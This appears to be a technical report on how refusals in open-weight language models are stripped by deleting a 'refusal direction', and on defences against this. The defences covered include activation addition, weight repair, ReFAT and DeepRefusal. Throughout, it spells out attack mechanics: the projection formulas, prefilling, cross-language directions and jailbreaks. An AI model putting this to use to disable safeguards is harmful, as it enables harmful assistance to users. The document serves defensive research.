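# Defences that keep or restore refusals in open-weight language models after the refusal signal is removed

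## The refusal signal and its removal

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Before release, developers usually give such a model safety training so that it refuses harmful requests, such as those for help with burglary or malware. Those refusals depend heavily on a signal inside the model that researchers can locate and delete. After the deletion, the model answers most of the requests it used to refuse and otherwise behaves much as before. This report calls the deletion "refusal removal", a term that covers abliteration and refusal feature ablation. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that public hosting sites already carry thousands of models without their refusals. Since 2024 several research groups have proposed defences, each based on some view of what the signal is.

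### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of processing steps called layers. All the models below are transformers, in which each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Each layer does this twice, first in an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens, and then in a small network called an MLP that works on each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is called an activation. In the Qwen 2.5 family, these vectors have 1,536 entries in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

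Each layer adds its output to the same running total, so later layers can read what earlier ones wrote. Many researchers think that models store concepts such as sentiment or truth as directions in activation space, so that an activation further along the direction expresses more of the concept. If refusal works like this, deleting its direction everywhere removes the refusal signal that later layers would otherwise read.

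### How safety training produces refusals

A pretrained model, or base model, only continues text. Developers then train it on example answers that people wrote, including refusals, and usually go on to reinforcement learning that rewards the answers people prefer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which base models already refused fairly often, which suggests that safety training amplifies mechanisms that formed during pretraining.

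Much of the amplification happens in the first few words of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a 7B Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers then forced the base versions of both models to begin each answer with a refusal phrase. This prevented most harmful answers, even though the base models had no safety training. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

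They also compared the chat and base models token by token along harmful answers, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. The gap was wide over the first few tokens and narrow afterwards. They attribute this to how chat models are trained. People who write training examples do not write half a harmful answer and then a refusal, and a model that always opens with a refusal during reinforcement learning hardly ever produces the harmful opening that the reward would penalise.

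Whoever runs the model can exploit this weakness by writing those first words themselves, which is called prefilling. The model then continues from apparent agreement. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Training on answers that start badly and then turn back to a refusal helps, but its effect is limited. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models with this deeper training refuse about 40% of the time once the prefill reaches 500 tokens. It also found that a simple classifier reading the model's activations could still trigger a refusal nearly every time, with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. So the model can still represent harm internally long after it has stopped refusing.

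### One direction that switches refusal on and off

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction linked to refusal in the activations of each of 13 open chat models. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction largely stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

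The estimate of this refusal direction is very simple. It is the difference in means, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removal is a projection. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ for the same direction scaled to length 1, it subtracts from an activation $\mathbf{x}$ whatever part of it lies along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$:

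$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Suppose activations had only two entries, averaging (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along this direction, and the harmless average has a component of 2. Removing these components leaves (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6) and (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The two averages are now identical, so a later layer could not use them to distinguish a typical harmful request from a typical harmless one. Adding the difference in means to the harmless average instead gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), so later layers would receive the average harmful activation for a typical harmless request.

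Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, point out that adding the refusal direction at a single layer is enough to make a model refuse, whereas suppressing refusals requires removing the direction at every layer, presumably because any layer left unchanged could write it again. This difference ought to favour anyone trying to restore the signal.

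For their main result, they translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages and found that removing a direction estimated from English alone raised compliance with harmful requests in all of them. Removing directions estimated from German, Chinese or Thai did the same, with compliance near or above 90% in most cases. A defence that guards only the English estimate would therefore let an attacker use a direction from another language to much the same effect.

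Refusal removal is attractive to attackers because it does little other damage to the model. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal signal from Llama-3 70B, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, went from 79.9 to 79.8, and its score on a school mathematics test went from 91.2 to 90.8. Scores fell more consistently on TruthfulQA, a test about common falsehoods (from 61.8 to 59.5 for the same model), perhaps because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are similar to those that models normally refuse.

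"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes its result as an existence proof and its way of estimating the direction as probably not the best one. The paper also leaves open what the direction represents, which might be harm or danger rather than refusal as such.

### Separability

The difference in means ignores spread. Two groups of activations can have averages that lie far apart and still overlap heavily, if each group scatters widely. Separability takes the scatter into account. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, define it by measuring how far each activation lies along the refusal direction, which gives one number $p$ per request, and then dividing the squared gap between the two class means by the sum of the two variances:

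$$d = \frac{(\text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}[p] - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}[p])^2}{\text{Var}_{\text{harmful}}[p] + \text{Var}_{\text{harmless}}[p]}$$

If harmless requests average 0 along the direction and harmful ones average 4, and each class has a variance of 2, separability is 16/4 = 4. With variances of 8, the same gap gives 16/16 = 1, and many requests fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. Doubling every activation in the first example leaves separability at 4, because the means become 0 and 8, both variances become 8, and 64/16 = 4. A defender therefore cannot lower separability just by shrinking the model's activations.

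The more clearly a model separates harmful from harmless requests, the more accurately an attacker can estimate the refusal signal. Reducing this separation could make the attack harder, but it could also weaken refusals, because the model may need the separation too. Wang and colleagues found that models often separate the two kinds of request poorly in languages other than English, and they blame this for weak refusals in those languages. An unaltered Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, against 1.9% in English. A defence that reduces separation therefore has to give the model another basis for refusing.

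### Whether refusal is one direction or several

Researchers have disputed the phrase "a single direction" ever since it appeared in the title of the 2024 paper. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found concept cones. A concept cone is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular basis directions with no negative weights, and in the cones they found, every such combination controls refusal to some degree. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. In the Qwen family, where they compared sizes, the weakest directions got markedly worse at controlling refusal as dimensions were added, and did so faster in small models.

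Perpendicular directions might still be parts of a single mechanism. When the researchers removed one direction in early layers, a second direction perpendicular to it also faded in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if removing either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed or came close, and each still affected refusal more than a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together suppressed more refusals, and removing four or more suppressed more than removing the ordinary difference-in-means direction. However, the researchers optimised all the directions toward the same target answers, which they list as a limitation on how distinct the mechanisms could be.

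Joad and colleagues estimated a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical directions, 0 perpendicular ones). Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, increasing both refusals of harmful requests and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusal. The effects of removing a direction differed more between categories. Without the safety direction, the three models they tested (7 to 9 billion parameters) stopped giving safety refusals but still turned down roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were unanswerable for other reasons. Removing a direction that mixed all 11 categories suppressed refusals broadly, so the categories do seem to share a common core.

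*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) offers a hint that the core signal for refusing harmful requests is compact. The activations behind these refusals varied mainly along a few axes, while substantially more axes were needed to account for 80% of the variance in those behind over-refusal.

The practical finding of 2024 still holds that removing one direction is enough to disable most safety refusals in many models, though it isn't the only direction that works. If refusal depends on several partly independent mechanisms, an attacker who removes one leaves others in place, and training might strengthen them. But if a defence protects or disguises only the difference-in-means direction, an attacker can look for another. These geometry studies tested models of at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Joad and colleagues say they make no claim about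 models of 70 billion or more.

### The defender's position

A company that hosts its own model can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month, because OpenAI cannot recall the copies.

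Filters don't help much either, because anyone who runs the model can leave them out. The same goes for a classifier that reads activations from outside, and for the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts ahead of every conversation. Arditi and colleagues found that the altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Deleting the prompt takes no skill. A defence for an open-weight model therefore has to be built into the weights.

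A defence also has to work the first time. In the threat model of Brugere and colleagues, the defender acts once, before release, and never sees the requests that the attacker will use to estimate the direction. The attacker has the weights and unlimited computing time. Muhamed and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who has limited resources and does no further training, but who knows which defence was used and can measure the defended model again. Repeating the measurement has removed much of the protection first reported for some defences. They also assume that the attacker has no copy of the model from before the defence was added. If the original developer has already published an undefended version, an attacker can download that instead, so these defences mostly make sense for a developer who applies them before the first release.

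Neither group tests against an attacker who retrains the model on harmful examples. Casper and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can at best make tampering burdensome. Tampering is hardly a burden now, since Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than five dollars in computing. Even a defence that a determined expert could defeat would raise that cost considerably.

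Researchers have tried four strategies. The most direct is to write the refusal direction back into a model that has lost it. A second is to delete the direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway, so that it learns to refuse without the signal. A third is to spread refusal over more of the answer, more neurons or more of the training data, so that no single deletion removes all of it. The fourth is to distort the attacker's measurement of the direction, by adding a false signal or blurring the measured difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so that the attacker deletes something the model doesn't need in order to refuse.

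## Putting the refusal signal back into an altered model

A hosting platform that wants to restore refusals to a model it serves can download the original again if the original meets its needs. Repair is worthwhile when the altered copy has something the original lacks, such as extra training for legal work. The platform then has to restore the refusals without undoing that training or making the model refuse harmless requests.

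### Adding the direction to the activations

The cheapest candidate is activation addition, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Wang and colleagues write it as follows, where $\mathbf{x}_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, $\mathbf{r}_l$ is the refusal direction at that layer, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength:

$$\mathbf{x}_l' = \mathbf{x}_l + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}_l$$

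Adding the direction induces refusals in an intact model, but the effect varies by language. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The model's safety training had barely covered Yoruba, so the direction probably had less of a refusal mechanism to act on.

In an altered model, the vector also has to survive the attacker's changes. The argument in the rest of this subsection is derived from the formulas, not from experiments.

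Take first an attacker who edits the weights. Every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream loses the part of its output that lies along the unit refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$:

$$W' = W - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W$$

No layer can now write along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, so every activation has a component of zero in that direction. The platform adds $c\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ at layer $l$. Each later layer $k$ adds an output $\mathbf{o}_k$ with no component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which means that at any later layer $m$

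$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x}_m = \hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x}_l + c + \sum_k \hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{o}_k = 0 + c + 0 = c$$

The added vector therefore stays at full strength through the final layer. In an unaltered model, later layers could partly cancel it. The edit also leaves unchanged the matrices that read from the residual stream, so later layers can still respond to the vector.

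An attacker can instead leave the weights alone and run extra code that projects the direction out of the activations at every layer. The next projection then deletes the platform's vector along with everything else in that direction:

$$(\mathbf{x} + c\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}) - \big(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot(\mathbf{x} + c\,\hat{\mathbf{r}})\big)\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

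The result does not depend on $c$. At best, the vector affects one layer before the next projection removes it. But the projection code is separate from the weights, so a platform that wants refusals back can stop running it.

Even where the vector survives, adding it back doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In the two-number example of the previous section, removal left both the harmful and the harmless average at (0.8, −0.6). Adding (3, 4) to each gives (3.8, 3.4), so the model is pushed equally towards refusing both kinds of request. To restore selective refusals this way, the platform would have to add the vector only when some other signal indicates harm.

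### A test on models damaged by fine-tuning

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tried activation addition on models that had lost their refusals through harmful fine-tuning rather than removal of the refusal direction. They fine-tuned six chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on up to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They used low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the weight matrices that leave the original weights frozen. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 to 96% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning and none after training on 100 examples.

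The repairer in this study has the original model and the damaged one, but not the attacker's training examples. The researchers took the refusal direction from the original and added it to various groups of adjacent layers in the damaged model, testing four strengths and two rules for adding it. On Llama, the best combination raised the refusal rate to 0.37, compared with 0.92 in the clean model. One combination on a Qwen model raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.99 in the clean model, but the repaired model also refused 66% of harmless prompts, while the clean model refused none.

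To see why so few refusals came back on Llama, they replaced the damaged model's whole activation at one layer with the clean model's activation for the same text, repeating this for every new token. Replacement at layer 12 restored almost nothing, while replacement at layer 15 brought refusals back to between 0.77 and 0.91. The later layers could evidently still produce refusals when they received the right input. This result gives a ceiling for comparison, but the method isn't a practical repair because it requires running the clean model alongside the damaged one.

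They then added back only the largest single direction in the difference between the clean and damaged activations. On Llama and Yi, this recovered at most 39% of what the full replacement had recovered, and nothing at some layers. On OLMo-2-13B, it recovered 89% at one layer and 100% at another. These comparisons cover only four damaged models, but they suggest that fine-tuning Llama did more than remove one direction, and that restoring one direction was unlikely to be enough.

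Refusal removal should be easier to reverse because the attacker deletes one known direction, although later layers compute from the altered activations and spread the difference into other directions. The 0.37 result doesn't establish how well addition would work in that case, but it shows that a useless repair can look successful when the refusal rate is measured only on harmful requests.

The same study has some evidence on the missing signal for harm. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on clean Llama and applied it unchanged to the damaged versions. Its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, was 0.892 to 0.997, though a classifier that only counted words scored about 0.84. Base models without safety training separated the prompts nearly as well as their chat versions, so the ability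 seems to come from pretraining and might therefore survive refusal removal too.

The probe ranked requests well, but using its scores to decide which ones to flag was harder. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores, so the probe's old cut-off often did little better than chance. Resetting the cut-off with harmless prompts helped in many cases but made others worse. Lee and colleagues did not use the probe to restore refusals, so their work does not test adding the vector only to requests that a probe flags.

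### Adding or subtracting weights

A repair to the weights avoids the problem of the uniform push, because weights compute a different output for each request. In 2024 Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed restoring the safety of fine-tuned models by simple arithmetic. They subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one, and add the difference, a "safety vector", to the damaged model:

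$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{damaged}} + \beta\,(W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}})$$

$\beta$ sets the strength of the addition. The method was designed to repair damage from fine-tuning, and it is rather poorly suited to reversing refusal removal. If $\beta$ is 1 and the unaligned model is the base model, the addition restores what safety training contributed along the refusal direction, but not the base model's original component there. The attacker's edit left safety training intact in all other directions, so the addition applies it a second time there. This too is a derivation, and the effect on a real model could be small or large.

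Someone who has the original weights can do better by copying back only the missing part:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{altered}} + \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W_{\text{original}}$$

The repair restores the original model exactly if the attacker changed nothing else. If the copy also had extra training before the edit, the repair keeps that training except for any changes it made along the refusal direction. The platform has to know which direction the attacker deleted. An attacker who made many small edits instead of one projection would leave no single missing component to restore.

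Lee and colleagues instead removed part of the harmful change from the weights. They computed the difference between the damaged and original weights and deleted its two largest components (the top singular directions). After short fine-tunes that changed only the attention matrices, this brought refusals back to between 0.76 and 1.00 on four models. Deleting two random components never brought them above 0.26.

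The repair was less effective after ordinary changes to the adapter's training. On Llama, the repaired model recovered 74% of its clean refusal rate, down from 99%, when the adapter also covered the MLP matrices, and 35% when training made eight passes over the data instead of three. Recovery fell to zero when an attacker who knew about the repair trained the adapter to spread its change over more components.

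A second repair used the difference between the aligned and base weights to decide which part of the harmful update to keep. After ordinary attacks, it restored refusals to at least 0.80, clearly better than shrinking the update by the same amount without regard to direction. Against the attacker who spread the change, both methods restored refusals to between 0.94 and 0.98, so the alignment information added nothing over plain shrinking.

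For a platform that wants to keep a customer's training, how much of its benefit such repairs remove matters as much as the refusal rate. In nine Llama adapters trained on a mix of harmful and legitimate examples, deleting just enough components to restore refusals kept 98% of the improvement in the probability the model assigned to the reference answers. But it kept only 28% of the improvement in how closely the model's own answers matched their wording, a loss the customer would probably notice.

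### Steering vectors that weaken refusals by accident

Developers also use activation addition for purposes unrelated to safety, and this can unintentionally damage refusals. They add a steering vector, a direction that changes some behaviour, such as how readily a model flatters the user. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) added such vectors to six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the behaviour, the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction tended to raise the rate. In the five models above 3 billion parameters, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in this rate between vectors under one simple attack, but in the smallest model it explained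 almost none.

This suggests removing the overlap from the steering vector before adding it. The method uses the same projection as refusal removal, but applies it to the vector and leaves the model's own refusal signal alone. It helped less than the strong correlation suggested, reducing the vectors' average effect on attack success by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers can make what remains of the vector suppress refusal again.

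Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore searched for a better direction to take out. Their method learns one direction for each steering vector. It tries to bring refusals of harmful requests back to at least their normal level, subject to limits on how much the steering effect may change and how many harmless requests the model may newly refuse. They tested it with three behaviours and seven ways of presenting harmful requests, and these were the average attack success rates:

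| Model | No steering | Ordinary steering | Refusal direction taken out | Learned direction taken out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The learned direction did much better than the standard refusal direction, and the steering mostly kept its intended effect. The limit on false refusals was essential. In one Llama test, removing it raised refusals of harmless requests by 13 points, and removing both limits raised them by 50.

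They also tried a shortcut that needs no new training for each behaviour. They averaged the directions learned for the three behaviours and removed the average from a fourth vector, for sycophancy, on Qwen2.5-7B. Steering with the original sycophancy vector had raised attack success by 10.6 points over the unsteered model, and the shortcut reduced that increase to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered level. So the harmful parts of different steering vectors overlap, but not enough for one correction to work fully for all of them.

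Leaving out the steering vector would have restored these models' refusals at once, so this problem is easier than repairing an altered model. Still, a platform that wants to add a refusal vector might get better results by learning one, with a similar limit on false refusals, than by using the difference in means.

### The operator has to want the repair

All of these repairs need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. An added vector or a corrected steering vector works only while the operator keeps using it. Repairs to the weights are saved in the model file, but they restore the same refusal direction, so anyone who downloads the model can remove it again.

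A company that fine-tunes models for customers has more control, because it also decides which weights the training may change. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers and trained the rest on 100 examples. When five of the examples were harmful, the model still refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests, compared with at most 10% without the freeze. With fifteen harmful examples, it refused 8 to 14%. Freezing can protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it won't stop one who adds them deliberately. An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware can ignore the freeze and every other repair in this section.

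## Training refusal to work without the signal: ReFAT and DeepRefusal

Before releasing a model, a developer can train it to keep refusing if someone removes its refusal signal. During fine-tuning, the training code deletes the refusal direction from the activations while the model processes a harmful request, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Without that signal, the model can only get better at refusing by using other information about the request. The developer turns off the deletion after training and releases the new weights, which run as fast as the old ones and need no cooperation from whoever hosts them.

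Deleting one direction removes very little of what the model represents about a text, so it still has other information to use. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each activation has 4,096 entries, so 4,095 independent directions remain. Some of them must still distinguish text about burglary from a cake recipe, or the altered model couldn't give useful answers about either.

### Jailbreaks that suppress the same signal

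*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of training as ReFAT. It addressed jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, more than edited weights. The researchers applied four kinds of jailbreak to 400 harmful requests and measured how the successful ones moved the activations of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. All four kinds moved the activations towards the harmless side of the refusal direction, much more than chance would explain. When the researchers reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks almost entirely stopped working.

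A jailbreak prompt seems to affect a model in roughly the same way as removing its refusal direction. If that is right, a developer can train against many jailbreaks at once by deleting the direction during training, without writing any jailbreak prompts.

This would save a lot of computing. Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by attacking it during training. At each step, the developer searches for the change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the activations $\mathbf{H}(x)$ that does most to turn a refusal into compliance, and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model refuses in spite of it:

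$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\; s_\theta\big(\mathbf{H}(x)+\boldsymbol{\delta}\big)\Big]$$

The score $s$ rises as refusal becomes more likely relative to compliance, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ must stay within a set size. The inner search takes most of the computation. R2D2, which searches for worst-case prompts, needs 2,566 forward passes (runs of the model on an input) and 6 backward passes (which work out how each weight should change) for every weight update. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) searches for worst-case changes to the input vectors, and latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same in the residual stream. Each needs 11 forward and 11 backward passes per update.

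ReFAT skips the search for the worst-case change and deletes the refusal direction instead. To justify this, Yu and colleagues compared the direction with 99 random changes of the same size for each request. Directions taken from the last few layers undermined refusals more than nearly all the random ones. This is rather weak evidence that they are close to the worst case. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with any given direction, so 99 random tries are unlikely to come near the most damaging change. A search might have found a change more damaging than deleting the refusal direction.

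### How ReFAT trains

The training data contain harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Write $\mathbf{H}_{-r}(x)$ for the activations after the training code has deleted the refusal direction, and $y$ for the answer the model should give. The loss on harmful requests is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = -\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid \mathbf{H}_{-r}(x))\big] \;-\; (1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid \mathbf{H}(x))\big]$$

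and the loss on harmless requests is the ordinary one, with nothing deleted:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid \mathbf{H}(x))\big]$$

Training minimises the sum of the two. The removal probability $p$ sets how often the model has to refuse without its usual signal.

Suppose a model gives a certain refusal a probability of 0.9 when the signal is present and 0.01 when it is missing. Ordinary refusal training never deletes the signal ($p = 0$), so the loss is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11, which leaves the model little to learn. With $p = 0.5$, the loss is 0.5 × 4.61 + 0.5 × 0.11 ≈ 2.36, and about 98% of it comes from the cases with the signal deleted, so training concentrates on those cases. With $p = 1$, the model would never be trained to refuse with the signal present, which is how most people will use it. Yu and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and chose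 0.5 as the best balance between requests with and without an attack.

The refusal direction can change as the weights change, so the training code recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests. It computes a separate direction for each layer and removes these directions from roughly the last three quarters of the layers, because training was most stable when it removed them there or in the last half.

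Measuring an average takes only forward passes. Over a whole run, ReFAT needs 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass per update, compared with 1 of each for ordinary fine-tuning. If both kinds of pass count equally, ReFAT uses about a ninth as much compute as CAT or LAT and about a thousandth as much as R2D2.

### ReFAT's original results

Yu and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. They tested on 400 other harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three automated judges. These were the attack success rates after removal of the refusal direction:

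| Model | No defence | Refusal training | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 43.9% | 36.5% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 44.6% | 67.2% | not tested | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | not tested | 64.4% | not tested | 18.8% |

The refusal training column is the fairest comparison because it uses the same refusal data without deleting the refusal direction. Refusal training had almost no effect on Llama. The ReFAT version of Llama gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests without any attack, so removing the direction raised that rate by less than three percentage points.

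ReFAT's lead was smaller against jailbreak prompts. For attacks in which an automated search added misleading text to the request, ReFAT reduced the success rate on Llama from 27.1% to 13.3%, while CAT reduced it to 11.8% and LAT to 9.1%. On Gemma, ReFAT reduced it from 61.4% to 11.6%, the lowest rate of the methods tested there.

The side effects were small. Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by 0.7 points on Llama and Mistral and rose slightly on Gemma. Compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 92.4% to 88.4% on Mistral and hardly changed on the other two. The defended models refused at most 6 of 5,700 MMLU questions, none of which should prompt a refusal.

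With its refusal direction removed, the original Llama opened its answers with a cheerful remark and went on to help. The ReFAT version also opened cheerfully, in one case with "The old 'don't do this' alert!", but then declined. These answers suggest that, after ReFAT training, removing the direction still changed the tone of the opening but no longer made the model comply.

Some jailbreaks still worked on the defended Llama, and these often led it to respond in another language, such as Italian, or in slang. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow set of English instructions used to measure the direction, and suggest using more varied instructions.

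### How DeepRefusal removes the direction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, kept the basic idea and changed both the choice of direction and the pattern of deletion. They call their method DeepRefusal. It measures the direction once, on the original model, before training starts. Every layer and every token position after the instruction supplies a candidate, and a candidate has to pass two tests on separate prompts:

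- Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse, even when the request is harmless.
- Deleting it from the activations makes the model answer harmful requests.

The training then uses the single candidate that does best on both tests. The tests guard against choosing a difference in means that reflects some incidental contrast between the two sets of prompts, such as their topics or style. Training against such a direction would teach the model nothing about refusal and might damage whatever the direction represents.

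ReFAT makes one random choice for a whole batch of requests and then deletes the direction from all the selected layers or from none. DeepRefusal makes many small random choices. A variable $Q_l$ decides with probability $p$ whether to touch layer $l$, and a second variable $M_{l,t}$ decides with the same probability whether to touch token position $t$ in that layer:

$$\mathbf{h}'_{l,t} = \mathbf{h}_{l,t} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{l,t})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

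The training code draws these variables separately for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. With $p = 0.5$, it deletes the direction at a quarter of all places. The signal might be missing in layer 10 and present again at some positions in layer 11, and the model has to refuse with whatever is left. Some of these positions are in the answer, so training also covers losing the signal partway through a refusal. As written, the formula applies to harmless examples too, whereas ReFAT does not modify those.

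To protect against prefilling as well, DeepRefusal trains on examples that begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal, as in the deeper training that Qi and colleagues proposed. These examples have a weight of 0.2 in the loss, and the rest have 0.8.

### DeepRefusal's original results

Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on 2,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples, plus 500 meant to reduce over-refusal. One pass over the data took about 45 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor. They tested on 500 harmful requests. The results for Llama-3-8B show what each half of the method contributes:

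| Training | Attack success after removal | Attack success after prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Refusals only | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| Random removal only | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Training against one attack gave almost no protection from the other. A model can learn to recover from a harmful opening inserted into its response but still rely on the refusal direction to do so. It can also learn to refuse without that direction and still continue a harmful opening. A defence that reports results for only one kind of attack may therefore be vulnerable to the other.

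The undefended Llama-3-8B scores 92.5% here and 53.3% in Yu and colleagues' table. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the judges, test requests and attacks differ. Yu and colleagues reset the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless requests instead of deleting it. In the two-number example, this would turn the average harmful activation (5, 5) into the harmless average (2, 1), while deletion would give (0.8, −0.6). They did this because harmless requests in Llama-3-8B don't average near zero along the direction, and deletion damaged the model in early trials.

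DeepRefusal also did well against most jailbreak prompts. When requests were disguised as programming tasks, attack success fell from 87.1% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 89.6% to zero on Gemma, but only from 86.5% to 73.5% on Mistral. Plain harmful requests in Tamil, Marathi, Malayalam, French and Chinese succeeded 20 to 29% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B and less than 1% of the time against the defended version. These models still had their refusal direction, so the language results don't show whether removing it would work better in another language.

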